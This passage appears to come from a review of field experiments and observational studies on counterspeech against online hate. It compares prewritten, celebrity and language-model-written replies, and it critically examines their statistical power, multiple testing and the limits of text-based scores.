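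The logic is valid, but it needs evidence that the effects differed, and Munger's evidence for this is weaker than it looks. He compared each group with the control group and did not report direct tests between the four groups. One effect can be statistically significant and another not even when the two are almost the same size, especially with about 50 people in a group. He did predict, before collecting the data, that white accounts with many followers would have the largest effect, which strengthens his evidence. But he also predicted medium-sized effects for two of the other groups, and those did not appear.

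Munger also divided the men by how much they revealed about themselves. The reduction appeared among the 158 who gave neither a real name nor a photograph. Among the 84 who gave at least one of these, no sender reduced the use of the slur, and men who heard from a black account with few followers used it 0.28 times more per day in the first week. If this is right, the same sentence reduced use of the slur among some recipients and increased it among others. However, the finding needs replication, because the 84 men were split among five groups of about 17 and Munger had expected anonymous users to respond less.

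Wording can still matter. Munger (2021), in *Don't @ Me*, replied to people who were uncivil in political arguments before the 2016 US election, and found that messages with a moral appeal reduced incivility more than messages without one. A text score might detect that kind of difference, so it could still be useful for choosing between two drafts that the same account would send to the same person.

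Even then, the best draft may depend on the sender. Suppose that draft A prevents four hateful posts when a well-known account sends it but none when an unknown account does, while draft B prevents two when the well-known account sends it and one when the unknown account does. Draft A is then better for the well-known account, and draft B for the unknown one. A score based only on the text ranks the drafts the same way for both accounts, so it will rank the less effective draft higher for one of them.

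### Shared religion and a religious endorsement

Siegel and Badaan (2020), in *#No2Sectarianism*, varied the message instead of the sender. They found 957 Twitter users, most of them in the Gulf states, who had posted Arabic slurs against Shia Muslims. In early 2018, they sent some of these users one of five messages. Two messages appealed to the Arab identity that the user shared with Shia Arabs, and two appealed to their shared identity as Muslims. One message in each pair included an endorsement from elite figures. The fifth message mentioned no shared identity.

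The table shows how the number of anti-Shia tweets per user changed in each period after the message, compared with the control group. Asterisks mark statistically significant effects.

| Message | Day 1 | Days 2–7 | Days 8–14 | Days 15–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab identity | 0.07 | 0.12 | −0.25 | −0.40 |
| Arab identity, endorsed | 0.24 | 0.07 | −0.56 | −0.46 |
| Religious identity | 0.01 | −0.42 | −0.22 | 1.38 |
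| Religious identity, endorsed | −0.95* | −1.63* | −2.82* | −6.41* |
| No shared identity | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.79 | −1.66 |

Only the endorsed appeal to shared religion worked, and its effect was clearly different from that of the same appeal without an endorsement. For days 15 to 30, the two differed by nearly eight tweets, which is more than four times the standard error of the difference, by a rough calculation from the published figures.

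The message probably had some effect, but the table may well overstate it. On the first day, the average in the successful group fell by 0.93 tweets, but users in the experiment as a whole had sent an average of only 0.78 on the matching day beforehand. A count can't fall below zero, so this group must have started out above average. People who are posting unusually heavily tend to return to their normal level without any intervention, which probably explains some of the apparent effect. Siegel and Badaan also fitted a model that takes account of each user's earlier count. If its coefficients are logarithms, as their negative signs imply, it still shows reductions of between a half and three quarters.

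The wording included the endorsement, so this experiment does not test identical text a second time. A classifier could learn to detect endorsements, but it would also have to learn that the endorsement worked with an appeal to religion and not with an appeal to Arab identity, presumably because of the standing of religious leaders among these users. Scores for fluency, relevance or politeness would not reflect this difference.

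Siegel and Badaan found no significant effect among users in Yemen, Syria and Iraq in the first two weeks, and suggest that criticism on Twitter may not be enough to influence people who live with sectarian violence. They also caution that this group was small. The estimates for days 15 to 30 support that caution. The successful message reduced anti-Shia tweets by 6.15 in the conflict zones and 6.71 in the Gulf. These effects look similar, but there were too few users in the conflict zones to measure the effect there precisely.

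They also tested similar messages in a survey experiment with 500 adults in Lebanon. Again, only the endorsed appeal to religion significantly lowered people's ratings of sectarian tweets. It is encouraging that the same message worked best in both the survey and the field experiment, but with so few messages, this could be due to chance.

### Empathy, humour and warnings

Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021), in *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, compared strategies that charities already use. They randomly assigned 1,350 English-speaking Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic messages to four groups. One group received replies that appealed to empathy, another received humorous replies, a third received warnings of consequences, and the fourth received no reply.

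Messages based on empathy increased deletion of the hateful tweet by 0.2 standard deviations and reduced new xenophobic tweets over the next four weeks by 0.1 standard deviations. Messages using humour or warnings had no consistent effect.

Standard deviations are useful for comparing studies but don't mean much to someone deciding whether to spend an afternoon replying to strangers. For a yes-or-no outcome such as deletion, the standard deviation depends only on the share of people, *p*, who do it:

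standard deviation = √(*p* × (1 − *p*))

In the later experiment by Gennaro and colleagues, about 7 per cent of all users deleted their tweet, so the standard deviation was about 0.26. If deletion was about as common in the 2021 experiment, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would be about five percentage points, or one extra deletion for every 20 replies.

The effect on later tweets, about a tenth of a standard deviation, is larger than it sounds. Immigration Policy Lab's summary of the experiment, *Empathy Helps Counter Hate Speech*, reports that users who received an empathetic reply posted about one third fewer racist or xenophobic comments than the control group. Both figures can be right if the standard deviation is more than three times the average, which happens when most people post very little hate and a few post a great deal. This skew also makes the estimate fragile, because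 the result can depend on which group a few prolific users are in. A later trial with machine-written replies did not reproduce the benefit of empathy.

The evidence comparing strategies with each other is weaker than the evidence comparing them with silence. The finding of "no consistent effect" for humour and warnings doesn't show that they are useless, and the effect of humour may vary more from one message to another than the effect of empathy does. Still, the result gives charities some reason to try empathy first. None of the replies in the experiments by Munger, Siegel and Badaan, Hangartner and colleagues or Gennaro and colleagues was a factual rebuttal, so they did not test the kind of reply that systems trained on CONAN mostly produce.

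Bilewicz and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence against hate*, reported that an intervention on Reddit reduced verbal aggression, a broader outcome than hate speech. Gennaro and colleagues cite this work alongside Siegel and Badaan's experiment when they describe the experimental evidence on messages of disapproval as mixed.

### Three ways of asking for empathy

"Empathy" covers several different things that a reply might ask of its reader. Gennaro and colleagues took three of them from research on face-to-face persuasion and compared them with a plain message of disapproval:

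- Perspective-taking asks the author to imagine belonging to the group and reading the tweet.
- Analogical perspective-taking asks the author to remember being attacked on Twitter, and says that members of the group must feel the same.
- Perspective-getting reports the experience of somebody in the group, such as a colleague who has been hurt by similar tweets.
- Disapproval says that the author may be angry but shouldn't use such language.

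The main analysis combined the first three into one group.

| Outcome over four weeks | No reply (632 users) | Disapproval (377 users) | Any perspective message (1,093 users) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted the hateful tweet | 5.1% | 6.6% | 8.7%* |
| Average likes for the hateful tweet | 1.98 | 1.50 | 0.91* |
| Average retweets of the hateful tweet | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Xenophobic share of later tweets | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

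Asterisks mark significant differences from the group that received no reply. After correction for the number of tests, the effect on deletion remains significant, but the effect on likes does not (its p-value rises from 0.040 to 0.080).

The perspective messages raised the deletion rate by 3.6 percentage points, so a volunteer would need to send about 28 to get one extra deletion. The xenophobic share of later tweets halved, but the baseline was so low that this could easily be chance. The reduction was 0.08 standard deviations, close to the 0.1 that Hangartner and colleagues found, so the two experiments are more consistent than they appear from a count of significant results.

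Likes and retweets matter because they come from bystanders and help to spread the tweet. A deleted tweet can't collect any more likes, so deletion explains some of the drop, but probably only a small part. If the tweets that people deleted because of a reply would otherwise have received a typical number of likes, the extra deletions account for less than a tenth of a like per tweet, while the average fell by more than one. Perhaps a visible objection makes people less willing to endorse a tweet. Gennaro and colleagues suggest that this loss of approval could also discourage the person who posted the hate.

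The researchers classified 418 answers that authors gave to the counterspeech. In 180 of them, the author repeated the attack or turned on the replier; another 225 were neutral, and only 13 were apologetic. Here too, a volunteer reading these answers would probably conclude that the replies had failed, even though the counterspeech had raised the rate of deletion.

The researchers had expected perspective-getting to work best. Analogical perspective-taking had slightly better results on several outcomes, but the three strategies did not differ significantly from one another, and none was significantly better than disapproval. Only the perspective messages differed significantly from silence, but the gap between them and disapproval (8.7 versus 6.6 per cent) is small enough to be due to chance.

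The experiment was too small to show which message was best unless the differences were very large. Each strategy had between 337 and 399 users. With groups of that size, two deletion rates would have to differ by about six percentage points for a study to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That is more than the benefit of sending a perspective message instead of nothing. To detect a difference of two points, researchers would need about 2,800 users for each message.

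This makes it hard to check text scores against field experiments. The scores precisely rank drafts that all seem reasonable, but even a fairly large experiment can't show which of four reasonable messages works best. If a score had ranked the analogical message first, the results would neither support nor refute that ranking.

### Videos before anyone posts

People can reply to hate only after someone has posted it and someone has found the post. In *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026) tested a preventive alternative. They made a 42-second video in which Nigerian singers, actors and a comedian from several ethnic groups asked people to stop posting hate against other ethnic groups, because it contributes to violence and makes everyone less safe. They paid X (formerly Twitter) to show the video as an advertisement for 20 weeks,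 from November 2023 to April 2024.

The participants were Nigerian accounts that had posted, reposted or liked at least two messages that a classifier labelled as ethnic hate. The researchers checked 50 of these accounts by hand and judged that about 80 per cent had clearly engaged in ethnic hate. They divided the participants into 4,253 clusters of people who often mentioned one another, and randomly assigned each cluster to see the video or not. They then gave each person an 18 per cent chance of having their assignment reversed, so that both kinds of cluster would include people who did not see the video but had friends who did. The final analysis covered 73,136 users.

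X's advertising system showed the video to only 45.8 per cent of the experiment's treatment group. Across the whole group, including people who never saw the video, hate posts fell by 2.5 per cent compared with the control group, with a margin of error from about 0.2 to 4.9 per cent. Dividing by the share reached gives a reduction of about 5.5 per cent among people who saw the video at least once. The system displayed it 916,278 times to 17,650 people, an average of 52 times each.

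The average participant sent 3.9 hate posts a month, so a reduction of 2.5 per cent means one fewer hate post about every ten months. That is tiny for one person, but a campaign can reach tens of thousands of people without anyone reading their posts. The effect was clearer among people whose posts initially contained less hate (3.2 per cent). Among those with an above-median share of hate, the estimate was 1.9 per cent and not statistically significant. The campaign therefore has not been shown to influence the people who seem to need it most, although the two estimates are too imprecise to show that the effects differ.

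All the videos carried the same message, and the control group saw no equivalent video from unknown speakers, so the experiment can't show whether the celebrities, the wording or the repetition produced the effect. Several text scores also can't be applied, because they require a hateful post to judge the message's relevance or an expert reply to compare it with, and the experiment had neither.

### Less hateful, or just quieter?

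The campaign also reduced total posts in the treatment group by 4.6 per cent, compared with a 2.5 per cent fall in hate posts. Jahani and colleagues found no significant difference between the two declines, so the hateful share of what people posted may not have changed.

The two percentages are hard to compare because of how the researchers calculated them. To limit the influence of very heavy posters, they analysed log(number of posts + 1). Adding 1 makes little difference to large counts but shrinks changes in small ones. Consider a user who normally sends 133 posts a month, one of them hateful, and cuts both by exactly 4.6 per cent:

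- Total posts: log(133 + 1) − log(126.9 + 1) = 0.047, which would appear as a fall of 4.7 per cent.
- Hate posts: log(1 + 1) − log(0.954 + 1) = 0.023, which would appear as a fall of 2.3 per cent.

These are close to the experiment's results, and the example is realistic, since the median participant sent 133 posts and 0.86 hate posts a month. The campaign's results are therefore about what we would expect if people posted less but the hateful share of their posts stayed the same. They don't rule out a small change in that share, but they provide little evidence of one.

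Whether this counts as success depends on who is affected. Members of the attacked groups see fewer hateful posts whether participants post less hate or less of everything. But for an average participant with 417 posts a month, a reduction of 4.6 per cent means about 19 fewer posts, nearly all of them harmless. Supporters of counterspeech often recommend it because it does not suppress legitimate speech, so a campaign that works by making people post less has a drawback that a count of hateful posts does not measure. Jahani and colleagues did not preregister the analysis of total posting, but the 2021 experiment on empathy also found a silencing effect, according to Gennaro and colleagues. Gennaro and colleagues looked for one in their own experiment and found little evidence.

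Jahani and colleagues estimate that about 75 per cent of the reduction in hate posts persisted over the four months after the campaign. This figure does not come from comparing the treatment and control groups after the videos stopped. The researchers estimated how far each user's change during the campaign carried over into the later period:

later change = constant + adjustment for earlier posting + β × change during the campaign

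Jahani and colleagues found that β was 0.75. The calculation includes all users, and people change how much they post for many reasons. Somebody who starts a demanding job in January may post less in both periods without having seen a video. The method assumes that changes caused by the campaign last as long as these other changes do. They chose it because it gives a much more precise estimate than a direct comparison, but the precision comes from that assumption, so the 75 per cent is better read as a plausible guess about the campaign than as a measurement of it.

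### People who never saw the videos

If participants repost less hate, the people they used to repost may reach a smaller audience. Jahani and colleagues examined 400 accounts outside the experiment that had received at least 37 per cent of their reposts from participants. By chance, some of these accounts had more treated participants in their audience than others, so the researchers could test whether having more of them made a difference.

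The videos seem to have reduced the reposting of hateful posts. For each extra percentage point of an account's audience that was assigned to the videos, participants reposted its hateful posts 2.9 per cent less. People outside the experiment, who were never shown the videos, reposted them 2.1 per cent less. The second result narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.075), but accounts with more treated followers also lost significantly more of the outsiders who had previously reposted their hateful posts (p = 0.025). The researchers found no such effect on the friends of treated users within the experiment, perhaps because participants rarely reposted one another.

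Jahani and colleagues think X's ranking system is responsible. When treated users stop engaging with a small account, the system may show its posts to fewer people, even among those who have nothing to do with the campaign. This explanation fits the finding that the effect was concentrated among accounts that posted relatively little, which would depend more on each repost.

The size of the effect is harder to explain. Participants assigned to the videos reduced their own hate reposts by only 2.6 per cent. If an additional 1 per cent of an account's audience makes a cut of that size, the account should directly lose about 0.03 per cent of its hate reposts. The estimate among participants is 2.9 per cent, about a hundred times larger, so the ranking system would have to magnify the original change by that much. The reported fall of about 53 per cent in hate reposts for these accounts comes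 from applying the estimate for one percentage point to the much larger shares of their audiences that were actually treated. Because the estimate is based on only 400 accounts, the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

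## Field experiments with machine-written replies

A fixed message has to suit any hateful post, so it can't respond to what a particular post says. A language model can write a new reply to every post for a few cents. In *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024) tested on X whether such replies affect what people who post hate do next. As far as they knew, this was the first field test of the idea.

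Between 7 June and 26 July 2024, the researchers searched for posts containing any of 33 words, mostly slurs and names of religious or ethnic groups, and read the results to pick out the hateful ones. They excluded verified organisations, likely bots and people who had posted fewer than five times in the past week. They randomly assigned the remaining 2,778 users to five groups. Later they dropped 99 accounts that had changed their privacy settings or that X had suspended, and 15 people who opted out after learning about the study. This left 2,664 users, or about 533 per group.

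The replies used one of two strategies, an appeal to empathy or a warning of consequences. For each strategy, one group received generic replies, chosen at random from five fixed messages, and another received contextualised replies, which Meta's open model Llama 3 70B wrote for the particular post in two or three short, respectful sentences. A fifth group received no reply. The researchers checked the tone of each message and posted the messages from accounts with unisex English names, which they had opened at least three months earlier.

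Two weeks later, the researchers checked whether the hateful post was still there and collected up to 100 of each user's latest posts. They used a classifier to count the hateful posts and Perspective to score every post for toxicity. They then compared each user's average toxicity score with that user's average from the two weeks before the reply.

| Group | Deleted the hateful post | Hateful posts in the next two weeks | Change in toxicity |
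|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 7.13% | 9.07 | +3.44% |
| Generic empathy | 3.94% | 9.20 | +2.99% |
| Generic warning | 7.72% | 8.04 | +1.88% |
| Contextualised empathy | 3.74% | 8.18 | +9.74% |
| Contextualised warning | 5.21% | 9.16 | +4.54% |

Two of these measures can mislead. Because of the 100-post limit, the middle column is closer to a percentage than a count for anyone who posts a lot. A user who went from 400 posts to 200 with the same share of hate would show no change. The last column averages each user's percentage change, and this average can be positive even when average toxicity is unchanged. If one user's toxicity goes from 0.1 to 0.2 and another's from 0.2 to 0.1, the changes are +100 and −50 per cent, and the average is +25 per cent.

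### How strong is the evidence of backfire?

The researchers compared each kind of reply with silence, and each contextualised reply with the generic reply that used the same strategy. They adjusted for differences between users, such as follower counts and earlier hateful posts. Four differences were statistically significant:

| Comparison | Outcome | Adjusted difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
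| Generic warning and no reply | Hateful posts | −1.03 | 0.022 |
| Contextualised empathy and no reply | Deletion | −2.89 points | 0.0345 |
| Contextualised and generic warning | Hateful posts | +0.84 | 0.032 |
| Contextualised and generic empathy | Change in toxicity | +2.80 points | 0.048 |

"Backfire" could mean that a reply did worse than silence or that it did worse than another reply. Only the second row shows a machine-written reply doing worse than silence. Generic empathy replies, which were not machine-written, had almost the same result (−2.62 points, p = 0.055), so the result is better evidence against these appeals to empathy than against language models. For hateful posts, all four kinds of reply, including both machine-written ones, did better than silence in the adjusted estimates, but only the generic warning had a significant effect.

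The third row also gives a one-sided impression of contextualised replies. Contextualised warnings did worse than generic ones, but contextualised empathy was followed by about one fewer hateful post than generic empathy, although that difference wasn't significant. Averaged over the two strategies, the unadjusted number of hateful posts was almost the same after contextualised replies (8.67) as after generic ones (8.62).

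All four p-values are close to 0.05, and they come from 18 comparisons (four kinds of reply against silence and two contextualised replies against generic ones, on three outcomes each). If no reply had any effect, about one of the 18 would be significant by chance. Finding four suggests that some replies may have had an effect, but the comparisons overlap. The first and third rows both depend on the low count after generic warnings, so if that count was low by chance, two of the four findings are also due to chance.

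None of the four results would remain significant after correction for the number of tests. The strictest common method requires a p-value below 0.05/18, or about 0.003. All four would also fail under the milder method that Gennaro and colleagues used in their experiment with prewritten messages.

The result in the third row also loses significance, with the p-value rising from 0.032 to 0.107, when Bär and colleagues allow the effect to differ for subscribers to X Premium, whose posts the platform promotes. The new figure covers only people without a subscription and is therefore less precise, so it doesn't refute the original result. In the same analysis, empathetic replies appeared to make subscribers more toxic, but this analysis added more comparisons to an already long list.

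The experiment provides no good evidence that machine-written replies reduced hate, and only weak evidence that they increased it. The result is still disappointing for developers who expected tailoring to help.

### What a survey of the text could not detect

Before relying on Llama 3 to write warnings, the researchers asked 500 people recruited online to compare its warnings with human-written ones. People were equally likely to recognise both as warnings, but users who received the Llama 3 warnings went on to post a different amount of hate from those who received the human-written ones. If that difference is real, an intrinsic measure of the text missed an effect on behaviour.

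The survey was a reasonable check that the model had followed its instructions. Respondents weren't asked whether a warning would deter anyone, and the messages differ in ways that might matter. The generic warnings are almost entirely about the author's interests, mentioning job prospects, family members who may see the post and how long posts can remain online. The prompt for the contextualised warnings also included an instruction to explain why the post was harmful, so the published examples usually start with the harm to others and end with the risk to the author's reputation. One reply repeats an antisemitic slur to object to it, which some toxicity classifiers would penalise.

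The generic and contextualised warnings differed in whether a person or a machine wrote them, whether they addressed the particular post, and how much they said about the poster's future. The experiment can't show which of these made the difference. Including a group that received generic warnings written by a machine, or tailored warnings written by a person, would have helped.

The researchers also tried other models, including GPT-4, and saw no qualitative differences in the replies. This is some evidence that Llama 3 was not an unusually bad choice, but the researchers were again judging only the text, and replies that look alike to them might still affect recipients differently.

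### How small an effect could the experiment detect?

Bär and colleagues consider the possibility that they missed small benefits because they had too few users. They think this unlikely, because their sample was larger than those of earlier studies. But the sample was split five ways, and what matters is the size of each group and of the effect. For two groups of *n* users and a deletion rate of *p*, the smallest difference that an experiment can reliably detect is roughly:

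2.8 × √(2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

The multiplier of 2.8 combines the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance with an 80 per cent chance of reaching it. With a deletion rate of 7.13 per cent and 533 users per group, the smallest effect the experiment could be expected to detect is 4.4 percentage points, a rise in deletion from about 7 to 11.5 per cent.

| True increase in deletion | Chance of a significant result |
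|---|---|
| 2 points | 22% |
| 3.6 points, as in the experiment by Gennaro and colleagues | 54% |
| 5 points, roughly as in the 2021 experiment on empathy | 79% |

The researchers' confidence is therefore justified only if they were looking for an effect as large as the one in the 2021 experiment by Hangartner and colleagues. Detecting an increase of two points would have required about 2,900 users per group, or 14,500 in total. An increase of that size would be worthwhile for a system that can reply to thousands of posts a day.

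The experiment was also too small to reliably detect a modest change in the number of hateful posts. The published p-value implies a standard error of about 0.45 posts, so the experiment could reliably detect only a change of at least about 1.26 posts, or 14 per cent. Detecting a 5 per cent reduction would have required about 4,100 users per group. Jahani and colleagues needed 73,136 users to detect a 2.5 per cent reduction after their celebrity videos.

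Low power also makes significant results less trustworthy. In this experiment, a difference in deletion between empathy and silence had to be at least 2.7 points to be significant. If the true effect were one point, any significant estimate would be at least 2.7 times the size of the true effect, and it could have the wrong sign. The reduction of 1.03 hateful posts after generic warnings is smaller than the experiment could reliably detect, so it may well be an overestimate.

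Lack of power can't explain the results for empathy, however. An experiment that is too small often misses a benefit, but it seldom finds a substantial difference in the opposite direction. Allowing for sampling error, the true effect of generic empathy on deletion lies between a fall of 5.3 points and a rise of 0.1, which leaves almost no room for the benefits found earlier.

### The conflict over empathy and warnings

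In the 2021 experiment, empathetic messages increased deletion and warnings had no consistent effect. In 2024, deletion fell after empathetic messages, and only warnings significantly reduced hate.

The two results on warnings are compatible. The reduction after generic warnings in 2024 was roughly 0.14 standard deviations. The 2021 experiment had about 340 users per group and could reliably detect only effects above about 0.2, so it could easily have missed a benefit of that size.

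The conflicting results on empathy are harder to attribute to chance. Gennaro and colleagues found that messages asking authors to consider a minority's perspective raised deletion by 3.6 points, while the generic empathy messages in 2024 lowered it by 2.6. This 6.2-point gap is roughly calculated to be more than three times its standard error. People wrote both sets of messages in advance, so the difference can't be due to language models.

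Bär and colleagues suggest that X has changed since the two experiments that favoured empathy, which took place before Elon Musk bought the platform in October 2022. Reports since then describe it as more hostile, and users who no longer expect to face consequences for posting hate may see less reason to back down. This is plausible, but the deletion rates among users who received no reply don't support it. In 2024, 7.1 per cent of these users deleted their posts within two weeks, compared with 5.1 per cent within four weeks in the experiment by Gennaro and colleagues. The two samples differ in other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that users have become less likely to reconsider.

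The high deletion rate among users who received no reply might also be partly luck. The same 533 users served as the comparison group for all four kinds of reply. If the true rate without a reply was 5.5 per cent and this group happened to reach 7.1, every kind of reply would look 1.6 points worse than it was. Empathy would still not look helpful, but most of its apparent harm could be due to chance.

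Differences in wording may matter too. The messages in the earlier experiment all drew the post author's attention to the group under attack. The generic messages in 2024 had to fit every post, so they could not mention any group. They say that words have power and that everyone should choose kindness, and only one of the five asks the author to imagine being on the receiving end. "Empathy" is the right label for both sets, and a strategy classifier would probably treat them alike, but an author could easily find the second set preachy. These differences can't be the whole explanation, because the contextualised replies mentioned particular groups and had the same low rate of deletion.

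The hateful posts also differed. Gennaro and colleagues studied xenophobic tweets, while the later sample included some posts that mainly insulted a public figure, such as one calling Joe Biden a Nazi and another calling the investor Bill Ackman a parasite. Asking for empathy with a minority makes little sense in reply to such posts. The model replied to the Biden post by defending the memory of people who suffered under the Nazis.

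### Did recipients recognise a machine?

Bär and colleagues also suggest that users may have realised that an AI wrote the contextualised replies and felt deceived or resisted the message as a result. They cite research in which people recognised tailored machine-written text more easily and reacted badly to machine-written expressions of empathy.

The experiment did not test this explanation. The researchers did not tell recipients that a model had written some of the replies or ask them what they thought, and they revealed the purpose of the study only after it had ended. The model wrote every contextualised reply and people wrote every generic one, so the results can't separate a dislike of AI from a dislike of being corrected in detail by a stranger. A dislike of AI also can't explain why deletion fell after generic empathy.

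Cosola and colleagues nevertheless treat the suggestion as a finding in their 2026 review, where they report that the researchers attributed the backfire to the undisclosed use of AI. Elsewhere in the review, they write that revealing AI involvement led to backfire and aggression, although no recipient had been told. The two accounts imply opposite advice about labelling bots, and the experiment supports neither. Experiments on readers have varied disclosure directly, with mixed results. A field test would need to send the same machine-written replies from accounts labelled as bots and from accounts without that label.

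### Replies that raters like

Cima and colleagues found that raters judged replies from some contextualised set-ups more persuasive than generic ones. This finding and the results on X do not show that raters prefer replies that fail in practice, because the two studies used "generic" and "contextualised" differently. For Cima and colleagues, the model wrote a generic reply after reading only the hateful comment, while a contextualised reply also drew on the conversation or the commenter's history. On X, Llama 3 read only the hateful post, so its replies, which failed, correspond to the generic replies in the rating study. Raters never saw anything like the fixed messages, and no one has tested on X whether adding the commenter's history would help.

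The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, but they don't support the inference many developers would like to make, that higher-rated replies work better in practice. In the experiment, only the fixed warnings significantly reduced anything. A developer who had read only the ratings might reasonably expect more tailoring to make replies more persuasive, and would probably have chosen Llama 3's replies instead. A relevance score would usually favor those replies too, since the fixed warnings don't mention the post's subject. To find out whether raters can predict such results, researchers could show raters the replies that users on X actually received, ask which would work best, and compare the answers with what those users did.

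### Fewer likes for hateful posts

An earlier trial on the same platform, which used a different measure of success, had more encouraging results. *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech* (Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues, 2023) tested replies to Polish tweets that attacked Ukrainian refugees. GPT-4 wrote replies of up to 200 characters and could draw on 23 articles the researchers had checked, on topics such as how much tax Ukrainians pay in Poland. The replies came from an account that described itself as a bot and had no followers. In August and September 2023, it answered 753 hateful tweets, and the researchers left another 729 unanswered for comparison.

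The researchers measured engagement by dividing a hateful tweet's new likes by its new views. They analyzed original tweets separately from tweets that were themselves replies, and repeated the analysis for tweets with at least 100 new views. Asterisks mark differences that were significant in their t-tests.

| Hateful tweets | Likes per 1,000 views: unanswered | Likes per 1,000 views: answered | Other users' replies per 1,000 views: unanswered | Other users' replies per 1,000 views: answered |
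|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, at least 10 new views | 34.6 | 26.6* | 3.2 | 8.1* |
| Original, at least 100 new views | 36.5 | 33.7 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Reply, at least 10 new views | 33.1 | 36.2 | 2.8 | 13.4* |
| Reply, at least 100 new views | 37.9 | 31.9 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

The main result is the 23 per cent fall in likes in the first row (p = 0.027). The test appears to be one-sided, because an 8 per cent rise in the third row has a p-value of 0.775. A two-sided test would double the first p-value to about 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers also report a smaller p-value from a simulation, but the simulation treats the average for the answered tweets as exact, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

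A more serious problem is that human checkers filtered the two groups differently. They removed tweets that were not really hateful from both groups, but they also removed 168 tweets from the answered group because GPT-4's reply was poor, off-topic or false, or cited the wrong article. The corresponding tweets stayed in the unanswered group. The model often went off-topic when a tweet contained a picture, video or link that it couldn't read, so the unanswered group probably had more such tweets. Tweets with pictures, videos or links might well attract more likes, whether or not anyone replies.

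The groups seem to have no longer been comparable. Among original tweets with at least ten new views, the top quarter of unanswered tweets each gained more than 1,701 views, compared with more than 606 for the top quarter of answered tweets. One reply from an account without followers is unlikely to have caused such a large difference. An intention-to-treat analysis would have kept the 168 tweets in the answered group even though the bot never replied to them.

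If the fall in likes is real, it would suggest that some bystanders were less willing to endorse a hateful tweet after seeing an objection. That is a worthwhile effect, and it fits the fall in likes that Gennaro and colleagues found with prewritten messages. It would not show that the tweet's author posted less hate, that refugees felt safer, or that anyone's view of Ukrainians changed, since a reader who withholds a like may still agree with the tweet.

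Replies to original tweets, excluding the bot's own, also increased after the bot intervened, from about three to eight per 1,000 views. The researchers did not classify these replies, so the increase may have come from people who joined the bot in objecting, or from the tweet's author and friends arguing back. On a tweet with 20 views, a single angry answer from the author adds the equivalent of 50 replies per 1,000 views. The intervention would look like a success if only likes were counted, but might look like a failure if all interactions were.

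About half of the bot's replies in the trial (398) included a link to a source. Hateful tweets answered with a link received about as many likes per view as those answered without one, but attracted more replies from other users. GPT-4 chose when to include a link, so the comparison is not randomised. Still, Podolak and colleagues found no sign that evidence made hateful tweets less popular, even though replies that include it may receive higher automatic scores.

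### Good conversations without a change in behaviour

A third trial tested whole private conversations. For *Taming toxic talk* (2026), Foote, Kumar and colleagues worked with the moderators of seven large Reddit communities. They invited people to talk to a chatbot about their online behaviour if moderators had removed their comments and Perspective had scored those comments as highly toxic. The trial ran from August 2023 to April 2024 with GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4, so it doesn't test current models either. No published field trial seems to have done so.

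About 12 per cent of those invited agreed, giving 893 participants. The researchers then randomly assigned some of them to a control group that had no conversation. This is a better comparison than one between people who accepted and people who refused, because the two groups probably differ in their willingness to change. But the results apply only to volunteers, and toxic comments are a broader category than hate speech.

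The first version of the chatbot asked people why they had written the removed comment. Depending on the group, it then used its own approach, told stories or appealed to the community's rules. Many participants became defensive or found it condescending, so the researchers wrote a more casual second version that asked about online conversations in general, or about something the person was not proud of.

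| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the invitation | 20% | 9% |
| Conversations with hostility | 29% | 11% |
| Conversations with self-reflection | 12% | 34% |

Judging by the transcripts, the second version was much better. Some people thanked the bot or asked for advice, and one promised to "spread less toxicity online". The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two versions, however, so part of the improvement may be due to the second version's gentler invitation, which fewer people accepted.

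Over the four weeks after the removed comment, neither version significantly changed the toxicity of participants' comments, the share of toxic comments, or the chance that moderators removed another one. The seven groups, including two control groups, averaged only about 130 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Even if the researchers combined all the groups, they would probably miss an effect smaller than about 0.2 standard deviations, as large as the best results for prewritten counterspeech.

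Foote and colleagues also checked whether the good conversations had helped participants, and found that people who reflected on their behaviour did not improve measurably more than people who didn't. Participants who had been more toxic beforehand were more likely to have hostile conversations, so the most promising transcripts came disproportionately from people with less to change. A developer who judged the chatbot by its transcripts would have credited it for differences between participants that existed before the conversations.

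## Studies of real conversations, and scores that predict what happens next

People write most counterspeech from their own accounts, deciding for themselves whether to answer a hateful post and what to say. Researchers who collect these exchanges afterwards can study far more of them than an experiment could produce. The field trials of prewritten messages mostly had between 50 and a few hundred users in each group, while one collection of German Twitter discussions contains more than a million tweets. Researchers can also follow a discussion to its end, including what bystanders add.

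The drawback is that nobody assigned the replies at random. People choose which posts to answer and how, and whatever guides that choice may also affect what happens next, a problem statisticians call confounding.

### Organised hate and organised replies

In *Impact and dynamics of hate and counter speech online*, Garland, Young and colleagues (2020) studied two rival groups on German Twitter. Reconquista Germanica, a far-right group with perhaps 5,000 active members at its peak, gave members daily orders about whom to attack and how. Reconquista Internet formed in late April 2018, after the television host Jan Böhmermann encouraged viewers to respond. About 62,000 people registered on its chat server within weeks, though only 4,000 to 5,000 stayed active.

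The researchers trained a classifier on nine million tweets from accounts linked to the groups. They labelled every tweet from the first group as hate and every tweet from the second as counterspeech, regardless of its content. The classifier therefore measures how closely a tweet resembles one group's usual language. They used it to follow political discussions from 2015 to 2018 and concluded that counterspeech, especially when organised, may help curb hateful rhetoric, though they made no causal claims.

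That caution was justified. Hate dipped briefly after Reconquista Internet formed, but mass street protests took place the same summer, and either could have changed what people tweeted. The sample is also unusual because Garland and colleagues collected discussions under the tweets of 23 news organisations, journalists and politicians, and relied partly on advice from members of Reconquista Internet about where the two groups were fighting.

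### How politeness can look effective when it does nothing

In an invented example, hateful posts are either mild or vicious. After a mild post, 20 per cent of authors post hate again in the same discussion. After a vicious post, 60 per cent do, whatever anybody says to them. People answer 1,000 posts of each kind, replying politely to 800 of the mild posts but only 200 of the vicious ones.

| Authors who post hate again | After a polite reply | After an angry reply |
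|---|---|---|
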